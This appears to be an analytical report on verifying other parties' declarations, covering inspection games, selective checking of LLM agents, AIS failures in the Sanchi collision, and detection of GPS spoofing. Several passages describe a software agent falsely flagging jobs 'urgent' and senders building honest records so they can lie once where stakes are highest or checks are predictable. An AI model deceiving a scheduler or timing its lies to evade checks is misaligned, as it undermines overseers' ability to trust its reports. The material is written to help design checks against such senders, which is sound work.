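The result about penalties depends heavily on assuming that the receiver can't commit to a checking rate. *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (Franckx, 2002) describes an objection by the economists Hirshleifer and Rasmusen that police can announce a policy and stick to it. Suppose the receiver announces that it will check 11% of declarations at random, and the sender believes it. The sender would then lose 1 on average by lying, so it doesn't lie. The receiver loses 0.55 per declaration to checking, while in the game without commitment it loses 5 per declaration whether it checks or not. A heavier penalty now helps too, because with F at 190 the receiver need only check slightly more than 5% of declarations.

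*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats committing to a rate of checks as a natural part of inspection. A software operator may find this easier than a police force would, since it can publish the rate and write it into the code. But once senders stop lying, the checks find no lies, and the operator will be tempted to switch them off.

The result also assumes that each side has only two choices. In Franckx's model, where people choose among several levels of compliance, small changes in the fines don't affect how they behave, but large ones can.

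The players must also adjust to each other as the theory predicts, but people may not. Rauhut and Junker (2009) concluded from laboratory experiments that, in the words of their title, "Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making." Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated finite populations whose members copied whichever behavior had the higher payoff. Crime was suppressed both by heavy penalties and by penalties barely above the gain from crime. It was most likely to take over at penalties in between. Operators of software agents therefore have reason to test whether a penalty deters the agents they deal with.

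### Choosing which declarations to check

When a receiver can check only some declarations, choosing the ones that look doubtful can backfire. Krishnamaneni and Kurni (2026), in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, calculated when this would happen in a model where nine agents vote on a yes-or-no question. Each agent is normally wrong 20% of the time, but in one case in ten they share the same bad evidence and each is wrong 80% or 90% of the time. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can overrule the majority in about a quarter of cases.

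| How the verifier's cases are chosen | Wrong verdicts, bad evidence misleads 80% | Wrong verdicts, bad evidence misleads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 11.57% | 11.75% |
| At random | 9.06% | 9.41% |
| Closest votes | 7.93% | 9.98% |
| Largest expected gain | 7.93% | 6.73% |

When the bad evidence misleads 90% of the agents, it often produces a unanimous vote. Unanimous verdicts are wrong 24% of the time in that case, so they are the ones to check first. These are exact results from an artificial model, not measurements of working agents. In the model, the value of checking also depends on the verifier's independence. If the verifier always fails when the agents share bad evidence, and that evidence misleads 80% of them, checking every case leaves 11.80% of verdicts wrong, slightly more than with no checks.

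In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), a coding agent that checked its own work only in the closing phase checked 4% of its steps and solved 76.6% of its tasks, at 1.29 times the cost of working without checks. When it checked every fifth step, it checked 21% of its steps and solved 75.0% of its tasks. The difference in tasks solved could be due to chance, but checking only in the closing phase took about a fifth as many checks.

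### Unknown odds and patient liars

A receiver often doesn't know p and has to estimate it from past checks. Even with perfect checks, it would need about 540 randomly chosen declarations in a row to prove true before it could be 95% confident that p is below 0.56%. Checking less often saves money but makes the estimate slower to improve. In a test on maths problems, *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) checked a random tenth of the answers, which cut the computing time for a language-model judge by 90%. But the system took about 705 rounds instead of 70 to certify that its error rate was below the chosen limit.

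A sender's average lie rate can also hide a much higher rate among its high-stakes declarations. Suppose a sender makes 1,000 declarations and lies once. Its overall rate of 0.1% is well below the 0.56% threshold. But if ten of those declarations each put 100,000 at risk and the lie is one of the ten, the rate for that group is 10%, while the threshold at those stakes is about 0.006%. An attacker can choose to lie when L is greatest, so the receiver should estimate p separately for high-stakes declarations or check all of them.

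A predictable schedule of checks would also help an attacker choose when to act. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014), the inspector has fewer inspections than periods, and successive violations can bring different rewards. The inspector's best strategy is still to inspect at random.

A sender can also build a long honest record to exploit it once. Four of the six models in Chen's game cut their checks by roughly 60–85% when the scripted teammate was always right. When the teammate failed twice after three good games, Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 checks per game, compared with 1.3 for a teammate that never failed, but the extra checks came only after the failures. The teammate failed on a fixed schedule, so the game didn't test how well an agent could exploit trust on purpose. Chen also ran each schedule of failures only ten times per model.

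A receiver can protect itself by accepting a claim unchecked only when the sender would gain less from lying than it would lose by no longer being believed. The software agent that falsely marked a job "urgent" stood to lose nineteen minutes on later jobs if the scheduler stopped believing it. The scheduler could therefore accept the agent's urgent flags unchecked when they would save the agent less than nineteen minutes, and check the rest.

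## What must a ship do before it acts on another ship's broadcast?

The collision regulations require a ship's officer to keep a lookout whatever other ships announce, so the officer can't decide whether to check a declaration only by weighing the consequences. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREG) date from 1972, about thirty years before ships had to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), and don't mention it. The duties below therefore apply in full even when an officer's screen already shows the name, course and status of every ship nearby.

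### Looking out and judging the risk

Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout at all times by sight and hearing, and by all other available means that suit the circumstances, so that it can fully appraise the situation and the risk of collision. An officer who keeps watch by AIS alone therefore breaks the rule. AIS is an available means on a ship that carries it, so ignoring it may also break the rule.

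Under Rule 7, the officer must again use all available means to decide whether a risk of collision exists, including radar if the ship has a working set. Proper use of radar includes plotting, which means measuring another ship's position repeatedly to work out how it is moving. The rule also forbids assumptions based on scanty information. If the officer has any doubt, including because his checks were inconclusive, he must treat the risk as real.

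Under the rule, if the compass bearing of an approaching ship doesn't change appreciably, the officer must assume a risk of collision, because two ships that close on a steady bearing will meet. This check needs only a compass and a clear view. But there can still be a risk when the bearing changes, especially if the other ship is very large, is towing something or is already close.

### Relying on the other ship to give way

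When two power-driven ships cross and risk colliding, Rule 15 requires the one that has the other on its starboard side to keep out of the way. Rule 16 requires this "give-way" ship to act early and substantially. Rule 17 governs the other ship, called the "stand-on" ship.

| Situation | Stand-on ship's duty under Rule 17 |
|---|---|
| The other ship has to keep out of the way | Must keep its course and speed |
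| It becomes apparent that the other ship isn't taking appropriate action | May manoeuvre to avoid a collision |
| The ships are so close that the other can't avoid a collision by its own action alone | Must take whatever action will best help to avoid it |

At the start, Rule 17 requires reliance rather than just permitting it. The stand-on ship must stay on a course that may lead to a collision, expecting the other ship to turn, because the give-way ship needs to predict where the stand-on ship will be. If the give-way ship turns to starboard to pass behind and the stand-on ship turns to port at the same moment, the two manoeuvres can cancel each other out. Rule 17 therefore also requires a power-driven stand-on ship that acts early in a crossing to avoid turning to port, if it can, for a ship on its own port side.

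The stand-on ship relies on the other ship's legal duty to give way, so the other ship doesn't have to announce anything. The stand-on ship must also keep watching, because whether it may act depends on what the other ship does. This is conformance monitoring in which the other ship's behavior is compared with the rules instead of with a declared intent. The rule sets no distance or time at which the other ship's failure to give way becomes "apparent", so two careful officers might disagree about when to stop waiting.

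Rule 17 applies only when the ships are in sight of one another, which COLREG defines as one being visible to the eye from the other. In fog, Rule 19 applies instead, and neither ship has the right to stand on. So a radio broadcast alone never entitles a ship to hold its course under Rule 17.

The same condition applies to Rule 18, which gives priority by status. A power-driven ship under way must keep out of the way of a vessel that is not under command, is restricted in its ability to manoeuvre, is fishing or is sailing, with exceptions for situations such as narrow channels and overtaking. The priority follows from the vessel's actual condition, which COLREG requires it to signal with lights and shapes. A vessel not under command shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day.

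Those lights are a declaration too, and the same crew controls both the lights and the AIS status, so a lying crew could fake both. The ship's movements are better evidence, because a neat turn contradicts the crew's claim that the ship can't steer.

### What IMO's guidelines allow

IMO's guidelines for using AIS on board are in Resolution A.1106(29), adopted in 2015. The international convention on safety at sea (SOLAS) requires ships to take them into account when operating AIS. Paragraphs 32 to 44 cover the system's limits and its use in avoiding collisions.

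The officer shouldn't assume that the AIS display shows every ship nearby, because leisure craft, fishing boats and warships may carry no AIS, and a master may switch it off when he judges that necessary. The data it does show may also be wrong. A badly calibrated sensor can send false information to every ship nearby, and the AIS set's built-in integrity check can't establish whether the contents are true. According to the guidelines, it would be imprudent to assume that data received from another ship is as accurate as the data available on one's own.

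An officer may use AIS to help decide how to avoid a collision, but it doesn't replace radar tracking, and the officer shouldn't rely on it alone. The officer must still comply with COLREG, particularly Rule 7. The guidelines recognise AIS's potential as an anti-collision aid and leave open recommending it as one later.

The proposal to standardise AIS destinations, which IMO circulated in February 2026, would revise these guidelines but leave this advice unchanged. Crews would fill in destination, arrival time and draught from pre-installed lists, with free text as a fallback. The sponsors accept that COLREG takes precedence over AIS data and that mariners shouldn't rely too much on the data for critical decisions. They describe the proposal as not urgent, and its indicative timetable puts final approval in 2030.

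If it succeeds, the fields will be easier to read and probably more accurate. But a clearly written destination is still only a statement of intent, and officers may trust it more because it looks official.

### Sanchi and CF Crystal

On the evening of 6 January 2018, two large ships collided in the East China Sea, in open water with visibility of about 10 nautical miles. Sanchi, a 274-metre tanker, was carrying 111,510 tons of condensate, a highly flammable light oil, from Iran to South Korea. CF Crystal, a 225-metre bulk carrier, was carrying sorghum from the United States to China. According to the *Report on the Investigation of the Collision* (2018), from a joint inquiry led by China's Maritime Safety Administration (MSA), three of the tanker's crew died and the other 29 went missing, leaving no survivors. A fishing boat rescued CF Crystal's 21 crew.

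At 19:24 the ships were 9.8 miles apart. The tanker Sanchi was heading almost due north at 10.4 knots, and CF Crystal was heading south-west at about 13 knots. CF Crystal was on Sanchi's starboard side, so Sanchi had to give way if they were at risk of colliding.

CF Crystal's chief officer saw the tanker at about 19:31, roughly seven miles away. He checked the *closest point of approach*, which is how near two ships will come if neither changes course or speed. It hadn't changed, so he stopped paying attention to the tanker. At 19:34 he began a gradual turn from 217° to 225° to return to his planned route. When he finished at 19:42, the ships were 3.1 miles apart and his display showed a closest approach of 0.4 miles. He thought the tanker was a small vessel and posed no risk. He told investigators that he had judged this by AIS alone and hadn't seen the tanker's radar echo.

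He then handed over to the third officer, told him the traffic was clear and left the bridge. The third officer took the tanker for a fishing boat because of its AIS symbol. From 19:47 the lookout warned him repeatedly that the closest approach was down to 0.2 and then 0.1 miles. At 19:49 he ordered a turn to starboard. About a minute later CF Crystal's bow broke open the tanker's cargo tanks and the cargo caught fire.

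Sanchi's AIS was broadcasting the wrong course and speed. The broadcast position and heading (the direction the bow pointed) were consistent with the ship's own records, but the AIS calculated course and speed from the ship's speed log, using GPS only if the heading was unavailable. In the last ten minutes it broadcast courses between 17° and 25° and speeds of 7.0 to 8.5 knots, while the tanker moved at about 358° and 10.4 knots. The tanker's own radar screen showed the correct values, so it gave the officers no sign that their AIS was sending different ones.

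Gard's *AIS-assisted collisions* (2026), an article from a marine insurer, describes a radar image from a nearby ship, taken when a tanker's broadcast gave 021° and 8.8 knots. The tanker was actually moving at about 358° and 10.5 knots. Suppose a ship receiving the broadcast uses it to predict the tanker's position 12 minutes later.

| | Distance north | Distance east |
|---|---|---|
| Actual movement: 2.10 miles towards 358° | 2.10 | −0.07 |
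| Broadcast movement: 1.76 miles towards 021° | 1.64 | 0.63 |
| Error in the prediction | 0.46 too little | 0.70 too much |

By Pythagoras, the predicted position is wrong by √(0.46² + 0.70²), or about 0.84 nautical miles (roughly 1.5 kilometres), which is more than five times the tanker's length.

The error made the situation look safer than it was. At 19:32 the chief officer read Sanchi's closest approach as 0.9 miles, but China's calculation from the recorded tracks gives about 0.4. At 19:42 he read 0.4 miles, but China's figure is 0.1 or less. The 19:42 figure rises to about 0.6 miles if it is recalculated with the course and speed Sanchi was broadcasting, so the false broadcast could easily account for the difference. These comparisons need some caution because Iran and Panama didn't accept China's calculation, and because CF Crystal's voyage recorder had overwritten its data from before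 the collision, so the evidence of what its officers saw comes mainly from their own accounts.

### Which check would have worked?

The officer needed to check the tanker's course and speed, because the closest approach depended on them. Comparing its AIS position with its radar echo would not have exposed the error, because the position was right. An officer who saw the AIS symbol on the echo might even have trusted the broadcast more.

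Radar plotting would have done that. Gard explains that AIS calculates collision risk from movement data that both ships' sensors supply, whereas radar plotting measures how the other ship moves relative to one's own. An error in Sanchi's speed log couldn't affect that measurement. Surveyors later found CF Crystal's navigational equipment working normally, and a 274-metre tanker three miles away should return a strong echo. The officers more likely didn't look carefully, or had set the display badly, than had a radar that couldn't detect the ship.

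The bearing test needed even less equipment. From Sanchi, CF Crystal's bearing was about 021° at 19:24, 023° at 19:35 and 025° at 19:45. The bearing changed by only four degrees in 21 minutes, while the distance fell from 9.8 miles to 2. Sanchi's bearing from CF Crystal was the reciprocal, so it changed by the same amount. Hong Kong's investigators concluded from these bearings that a risk of collision had existed since 19:24.

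Authentication would have made no difference because Sanchi itself sent the false course and speed. The AIS alternative that IMO adopted in 2026 is designed to add authentication.

### What the broadcast doesn't explain

Sanchi's officers had good information and didn't use it. At 19:36, fourteen minutes before the collision, their radar screen showed the warning "AIS COLLISION" and turned CF Crystal's symbol red. Someone had turned off the alarm sound. The third officer never set the radar to track CF Crystal's echo, and he didn't call the master until 19:48.

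A fishing boat was also calling him by radio to ask that they pass port to port. He told his lookout never to answer such calls, because the other vessel might then do what it had said even if he hadn't understood it, whereas silence would force it to make its actions clear. This makes some sense when the two crews don't share a language, but he gave up a declaration of intent that might have been useful. He expected the smaller vessels to act, although size alone gives a ship no priority under Rule 18. At 19:45 he recognised that he should give way to CF Crystal but said, "Starboard side is full." A minute later the fishing boat was clear astern, but when his lookout suggested going a little to starboard, he asked why.

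The investigating authorities agreed that both ships had broken Rules 5 and 7, but they disagreed about the main cause. China and Hong Kong blamed Sanchi's failure to give way, while Iran and Panama blamed CF Crystal's turn, saying the ships would otherwise have passed safely. Iran and Panama also found that CF Crystal had relied on AIS alone to avoid collisions.

China's own figures partly support Iran and Panama. The projected closest approach fell from about 0.3 or 0.4 miles before the turn to almost zero after it. If the ships were already at risk of colliding, as Hong Kong found, Rule 17 also required CF Crystal to hold its course. But 0.4 miles was not a comfortable margin, since Sanchi's officers had set their alarm to sound for anything closer than 0.9 miles.

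Rule 17 permitted CF Crystal to act when the tanker Sanchi failed to, and Hong Kong faulted it for not doing so. By the last few minutes, action had probably become compulsory. Fully loaded and with its rudder hard over, Sanchi had to travel about 0.47 miles forward to complete a turn, which would take more than two and a half minutes at its speed. So at about 19:47, CF Crystal could no longer safely assume that Sanchi could avoid a collision alone, but it didn't begin its own turn until two minutes later.

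The joint report recommended that crews never rely on one source of navigational information. It also proposed research into using satellite positioning as the main source of the course and speed that AIS broadcasts. Using satellite positioning this way would have prevented Sanchi's error, but would make the broadcast more dependent on signals that attackers can jam or fake. The report also recommended giving ships with special cargoes their own lights, day signals and privileges under Rule 18. Some other crews might want to claim that status falsely, though port records would make a false claim about cargo easier to expose than one about steering failure.

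### Ships with no signal

Gard describes two other collisions in which a vessel's AIS signal appeared too late to prevent the accident. At 04:19 on 18 September 2020, a bulk carrier hit a fishing vessel in the Laotieshan traffic separation scheme, a system of one-way shipping lanes off north-eastern China. All ten of the fishing vessel's crew died. The bulk carrier's officers were relying mainly on AIS and the electronic chart, and hadn't plotted the fishing vessel or its companions on radar. The fishing vessel's AIS signal appeared only just before the collision.

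In July 2024, a bulk carrier bound for Subic Bay in the Philippines hit an anchored tanker that was transferring cargo to or from another tanker. Both tankers had been visible on the bulk carrier's radar since 22:50, forty minutes before the collision, but their AIS signals did not reach it until about a minute before impact. The officer on watch had time to plot them by radar, but he was judging the risk from the AIS data on his electronic chart. The chart system could have overlaid the radar image, but nobody had used that feature. The collision damaged all three ships.

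Weighing whether to check a declaration doesn't help here, because the officers had none to check. Officers who investigate only the messages they receive will never investigate a silent ship. The duty of lookout covers this case because it requires officers to search the water whether or not they have received a message.

Gard suggests that officers come to trust AIS because it quickly gives them a ship's name and closest approach, which can feel authoritative, and that they gradually stop making routine cross-checks. This is plausible and fits what CF Crystal's chief officer described. But Gard chose these cases to illustrate over-reliance, so they can't show how common it is or how many collisions AIS has prevented.

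### The cost of ignoring AIS

Radar works poorly behind a headland or round a river bend, and heavy rain or rough seas can hide an echo, but AIS signals can often still get through. A former seafarer and traffic supervisor writing for Gard found that AIS made up for radar's limits in bad weather and on winding waterways, and made it much easier to identify and contact nearby vessels.

Radar can also confuse two ships that pass close together. A tracking system follows each echo from sweep to sweep, and it may attach one ship's track to the other's echo, an error called target swap. An officer who thinks he is watching a ferry may then be watching a tug. Every AIS message carries its sender's identity number, so the receiver can keep the two apart. IMO's guidelines list target swap among the radar problems that don't affect AIS, along with clutter and the loss of a target after a fast manoeuvre.

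Some collisions might not have happened if officers had paid more attention to AIS. On 22 December 2022, a bulk carrier hit a fishing vessel in the Yellow Sea, killing 11 of the fishing vessel's crew. Gard reports that the bulk carrier's equipment classed the fishing vessel as a dangerous AIS target at 01:43, about seven minutes before the collision. The officers didn't select the target until 01:46. They hadn't plotted it on radar either, so the AIS warning was their best chance to notice the danger.

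The Sanchi collision also supports this argument. The AIS warning on Sanchi's bridge was correct. CF Crystal's third officer mistook the 274-metre tanker for a fishing boat, although AIS messages include a ship's type and dimensions. He would probably have realised his mistake if he had opened the details.

Officers should therefore pay attention to an AIS warning of danger before verifying it, even if the source is sometimes wrong, because taking a closer look is usually easy. A reassuring message needs more support, because an officer who believes it may stop looking. Rule 7 is consistent with this, since it requires officers to assume a risk exists when they are in doubt.

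### The code for autonomous ships

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) covers cargo ships that can operate to some degree without human interaction, including ships that people control from shore. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the code in May 2026 through Resolution MSC.595(111). It took effect on 1 July that year but isn't mandatory.

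IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) gives the timetable for making the voluntary code mandatory. In December 2026, the committee is due to re-establish a working group to plan a period of gaining experience with the voluntary code. Work on the mandatory version follows in 2028. IMO expects to adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, a government can decide how far to apply the voluntary code, but COLREG and SOLAS still bind the ships they cover.

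Under Chapter 16, on navigation, an autonomous navigation system should continuously monitor all the information necessary for safe navigation, analyse the current situation and predict how it will develop. It should be able to act in accordance with COLREG to prevent collisions. It should base that action on a risk assessment, act in good time and avoid creating another intolerable danger. People should be able to override the system immediately by means independent of it.

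The chapter sets these goals but leaves designers to work out how to meet them. It doesn't mention AIS, radar or cameras. It doesn't require the system to compare another ship's broadcast with its own sensor readings, or specify what it should do when they disagree. It also doesn't set a distance at which the system must detect a vessel without AIS. The code has a separate section on data management and quality, but the navigation chapter contains no test that would have detected Sanchi's false course.

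Under chapter 17, on communications, data passing between an autonomous ship and its control centre should come from authorised, authenticated sources, and the system should protect the data's integrity. Chapter 16 has no matching provision for data from other ships. This may be partly because AIS has no authentication to check, but a designer could still require the ship to corroborate AIS data with radar.

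Chapter 16 requires compliance with COLREG and with the navigation rules in SOLAS, so Rules 5 and 7 apply, and the AIS guidelines apply through SOLAS. These rules and guidelines were written for people, so an engineer has to turn "scanty information" and "appropriate action" into something a program can test. Chapter 16 also doesn't settle whether a camera image puts two ships "in sight of one another", although the right to stand on under Rule 17 depends on it.

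Some of this is easy to program for an autonomous ship approaching a vessel that declares itself "at anchor". Suppose the ship is two miles away at 12 knots, and its planned course passes 0.2 miles from the vessel. The vessel should first appear about 6° off the bow. If it is stationary, that angle will grow to about 12° after five minutes, when the distance has halved. If the angle stays at 6° while the ship holds its course, the two are on course to collide, even if the vessel still declares itself at anchor. Radar should show the difference well before the five minutes are up, which leaves the ship more than five minutes to turn.

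## Can a false broadcast be caught from its own contents?

Sanchi's AIS messages contained enough information to reveal the error in them. The tanker's declared course and speed were wrong, but the positions it broadcast were right. By Gard's figures, the positions implied by the declared course and speed would diverge from the broadcast ones by roughly 130 metres a minute. AIS messages include a flag that marks a position as accurate to within 10 metres, according to *A Large-Scale AIS Dataset from Finnish Water* (2026). A program on another ship could probably have detected the mismatch within a minute or two, without radar.

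A receiver can sometimes catch a false broadcast by *consistency checking*, which means testing the message against the laws of physics, the sender's earlier messages or other senders' messages. This needs no extra sensors, so the receiver can check every message it gets. But it exposes a false message only if the message conflicts with other information the receiver has.

### How often the typed fields are wrong

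The Baltic tanker records that Kiersztyn and colleagues published in 2025 give some idea of how often crews enter the wrong navigational status. The percentages below come from their yearly counts.

| | 2012 | 2017 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 2.19 million | 2.53 million | 2.76 million |
| No status available | 3.0% | 7.2% | 7.2% |
| "Under way sailing" | 0.81% | 1.33% | 0.43% |
| "Not under command" | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
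| Average speed when "moored" | 0.17 knots | 0.11 knots | 0.07 knots |

Tankers don't normally travel under sail, so nearly all the "under way sailing" records must be wrong. Officers may choose that option because they take "sailing" to mean "at sea". Kiersztyn and colleagues also treat "not under command" as an anomaly for a tanker, but this is less convincing, because a tanker's engine or rudder can fail like any other ship's.

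The average speeds show that tankers were rarely recorded as "moored" while travelling at full speed. In 2021, at most about 0.7% of "moored" records could have shown a speed of 10 knots or more, because a larger share would have pushed the average above 0.07 knots. For 2012, the limit is about 1.7%.

A stale status can also show a ship as under way after it has stopped. *Data Processing Framework for Ship Performance Analysis* suggests doubting a ship that reports "under way using engine" while in port at zero speed. Speed can't distinguish "moored" from "at anchor", though, since a ship is stationary in both cases. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* describes a ship that was moored for nine hours while its occasional position reports gave its status as "at anchor". A receiver would need a chart of the berths to notice the error.

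Older figures often combine wrong entries with missing ones. *WAY* (2025), a paper on predicting ships' destinations, cites an earlier study's finding that one AIS message in 14 had an incorrect or missing identification. A missing value is much less dangerous than a wrong one because the receiver can detect that it is missing. In Indonesian data, *Automatic Identification System (AIS) Data Reliability and Its Implications for Maritime Safety* found the draught missing in 6.77% of cases, but that figure doesn't show how many of the other draughts were wrong.

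A receiver can test some typed fields against each other. *Some methods for addressing errors in static AIS data records* (2022) used data from around large Florida ports to develop ways of correcting a ship's declared draught, beam and type. If a ship declares a length of 50 metres and a draught of 20, for example, one of the figures is almost certainly wrong. But if a 200-metre ship declares a draught of 10 metres when it is really 11, the check would miss the error because 10 metres is believable for a ship of that length.

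### Predicting where a ship should be

A position is easier to test than a draught because the receiver gets a new position every few seconds or minutes, and ships can't change speed or direction very fast. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) used this to look worldwide for GPS spoofing attacks in which a transmitter overpowers the real satellite signals across a whole area. They analysed AIS records of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025.

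They first predicted each ship's movement with a *Kalman filter*, a method that maintains an estimate of position and velocity and updates it with each new report. Between reports, this one assumes that the ship keeps its speed and direction. When a report arrives, the filter moves its estimate part of the way from the predicted position to the reported one. In one dimension the rule is

new estimate = prediction + K × (report − prediction), where K = P / (P + R)

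P is the variance of the prediction's error and R is the variance of the report's error, so the less reliable the prediction is, the more weight the report gets. Suppose a ship is heading north at 12 knots and last reported three minutes ago. The filter predicts that it is now about 1,110 metres farther north. If predictions are typically off by 300 metres and reports by 100, K is 0.9, and a report 200 metres beyond the prediction moves the estimate 180 metres. The filter also adjusts its estimate of the ship's velocity.

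Raymaker and colleagues then flagged any position that failed one of three checks.

| Check | A position fails if | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | It is more than 5 km from the prediction | Ordinary GPS errors reach hundreds of metres at most |
| Speed | The ship's speed exceeds 60 knots | Fast patrol craft reach 35–45 knots |
| Land | It is on land, beyond a 1 km coastal margin | Small errors near a coast shouldn't count |

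A prediction becomes unreliable if the ship is silent for long, so the filter restarts after any gap of more than seven minutes. Over 92% of the gaps in the paper's data were shorter than that. In the Indonesian data the median gap was 8,380 seconds (about two hours and 20 minutes), so the filter would have had to restart after at least half the messages.

A single bad position proves little, since a garbled message can produce one. The program therefore declares an episode only when at least 70% of a ship's positions in a 30-minute window are anomalous, or 21 out of 30 at one position a minute. The episode ends after 120 minutes without an anomaly. Under these rules, the program found 17,936 episodes across 2,663 vessels, with a median length of 40 minutes. Deviations accounted for 52% of the violations, excessive speeds for 45% and positions on land for 3%.

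### Interference, faults and lies

An episode on one ship could come from outside interference, a faulty AIS set or a crew falsifying its own position, which Raymaker and colleagues call *self-spoofing*. To tell these causes apart, they looked for other ships with the same problem at the same place and time, because a transmitter that overpowers GPS across an area affects many ships, while a broken set or a dishonest crew affects only one.

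For each episode, they drew a line from the ship's last normal position before it to the first normal position after it. Places where several ships' lines crossed were candidates for a shared source of interference. They then grouped the crossings with a clustering algorithm that required at least five within 50 kilometres, which is about as far as a ground transmitter can reach a ship's GPS antenna before the curve of the earth blocks the signal. They excluded ships whose episodes never coincided with another ship's, and merged clusters that recurred over time.

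This left 31 hotspots, which the researchers graded by strength of evidence.

| Evidence of spoofing | Hotspots | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive pattern, supported by outside reports | 13 | Black Sea, Red Sea, Gaza coast, Strait of Hormuz, East Asia |
| Distinctive pattern, without outside reports | 9 | North Sea and Baltic, Gulf of Mexico, Panama Canal, Canary Islands, Caspian Sea |
| Anomalies shared by several ships, with a less distinctive pattern | 9 | Chinese and Russian rivers, Celtic Sea, Adriatic |

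The first two rows cover the 22 hotspots for which the paper claims strong evidence. In the Black Sea, ships appeared to sail in near-perfect circles. Off Gaza, dozens of ships appeared to jump to an airport in Jordan. Several authors assigned each grade by agreement, but they knew which hotspot they were grading.

The evidence for the 13 is stronger than for the other nine. In the Gulf of Mexico, for example, almost 200 ships appeared to jump north–south or east–west on 31 December 2024, by up to thousands of kilometres. Raymaker and colleagues think spoofing is the best explanation. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026), a similar project, discards jumps almost exactly along a line of latitude or longitude, because an error in one coordinate can produce them. It would probably have discarded much of the Gulf event. Random errors wouldn't affect 200 ships at once, though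 a fault in shared receiving equipment might. Raymaker and colleagues found the same event in public US government data, which makes such a fault less likely.

Winkel and colleagues also require that at least two ships jump from the same area, typically within 10 kilometres of each other, to points within about 10 metres of each other. Even so, their program reports frequent events around Amsterdam that seem to repeat daily, with some ships appearing to jump as far as Africa. The researchers think these may be faults in the data. An anomaly shared by several ships is therefore good evidence of a common cause, but that cause may be in the system that collects the messages.

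### A tanker that falsified its own position

Raymaker and colleagues concluded that the tanker *Hyperion* was probably self-spoofing, or falsifying its own position. During its voyages between Russia and China, its AIS showed false positions inland near Vladivostok, while other ships on the same route reported normal ones. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom sanctioned the ship in 2025 for carrying Russian oil. Raymaker and colleagues estimate that between 16 and 215 sanctioned vessels probably self-spoofed, depending on how strictly they define an anomaly.

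A tanker's operator can hide the ship's location by broadcasting a false AIS position. Switching AIS off would also hide it, but the insurers and ports the tanker needs treat a missing signal as a warning sign. Port staff and nearby crews can see the ship for themselves, so the false position is meant to deceive regulators and trade analysts who follow ships by satellite and have no easy way to check.

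A fleet could in principle coordinate false broadcasts so that its ships looked like victims of interference. Raymaker and colleagues consider this unlikely, because a typical hotspot contained ships of five types from 30 flag states. In the median hotspot, 72% of the ships also followed the same pattern of displacement.

It is easier to make the reverse mistake and blame an honest ship. When an attacker spoofs the GPS of a single ship, the anomaly appears on that ship alone, so the method labels it "self-spoofed or faulty". A receiver could mistake this label for proof of dishonesty. *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (Park, Cho and Son, 2026) argues that AIS data alone can't establish the cause of one ship's anomaly.

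Two ships that share an identity number can also look like one ship broadcasting false positions. If one is in Busan and the other in Incheon, a program that joins their messages into a single track will show a ship jumping across South Korea every few minutes. Park and colleagues split such a track in two. If the two tracks overlap in time and no other identity number nearby shows the same pattern, they attribute the jumps to a duplicated number and discard the case. They also discard a message if a moving ship's exact position, speed and course have appeared before, since that suggests equipment has resent an old message. From about 966 million messages in Korean waters, they kept 48 events consistent with spoofing and 98 consistent with jamming, in which ships lose their GPS position.

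### The grounding of MSC Antonia

In May 2025 the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea and stayed there for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues attribute the grounding to GPS spoofing, although some of the press reports they cite describe the spoofing only as suspected. Before the grounding, the ship's AIS track jumped from its real route to a straight line.

The researchers found ships jumping to the same line four or five months earlier. On 21 January 2025, the bulk carrier *Charmous* appeared to leave its route for a straight track off Port Sudan, and at least 11 other ships within 50 kilometres showed the same displacement at overlapping times. The latitude of the false tracks matched that of *MSC Antonia* to the fifth decimal place of a degree, or about one metre, which is hard to explain without a common source.

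Someone running this analysis in January could have warned ships about the area. The analysis would have been less useful to an officer who needed to know whether the position on the screen was right at that moment. A ship's reported position at an airport in Jordan is obviously wrong, but a false track that runs smoothly through open water looks like a normal voyage. The program takes 30 minutes to confirm an episode. In that time a ship at 12 knots covers six nautical miles, and large ships need one or two to stop or turn substantially. The autonomous ship approaching an anchored vessel has only ten minutes.

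### What the thresholds miss

Strict thresholds avoid flagging ordinary errors, but they also miss some spoofing. The program misses displacements of less than 5 kilometres, which can be enough to put a ship on a reef. It also misses interference that lasts less than 30 minutes or affects fewer than 70% of a ship's positions in the window. If the interference affects only one ship, the clustering step removes it. Raymaker and colleagues therefore describe their results as a lower bound.

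That is reasonable if false alarms are rare, but nobody knows the true position of every ship, so the researchers couldn't measure either false alarms or missed attacks. Instead, they counted flagged ships in 22 busy ports with no reports of spoofing. Their figures add up to 89 flags among about 90,600 ships, or roughly one in 1,000. If all of those were false and the same rate applied to all 367,000 vessels, about 360 of the 2,663 vessels with episodes would be false alarms. The real number could differ a lot, because traffic in a port isn't typical of traffic at sea. Hamburg had the highest rate, 0.8%, because ships there shared identity numbers, and the clustering step should remove most such cases.

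The number of hotspots also depends on the settings. All 31 remained when the researchers moved the deviation threshold anywhere between 2 and 10 kilometres, but only 17 remained when they required 90% of positions to be anomalous instead of 70%. Hotspots with few ships tended to disappear first, so the method works least well where traffic is light.

### Cars that report each other

Connected road vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading up to ten times a second, and sign the messages to show that they come from an authorised vehicle. Engineers call tests for false content in these messages *misbehaviour detection*. The tests resemble those for ships but work on a much smaller scale. At ten messages a second, a car travelling at 20 metres a second moves two metres between messages, so a jump of 30 metres is suspicious.

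A *plausibility* test checks one message by itself. It might reject a message that reports a position beyond radio range, a speed of 500 kilometres an hour or a location in the middle of a lake. A *consistency* test compares messages. It can check whether the distance a car has moved matches its declared speed, whether two cars report occupying the same space, or whether the first message received from a car places it only 20 metres ahead.

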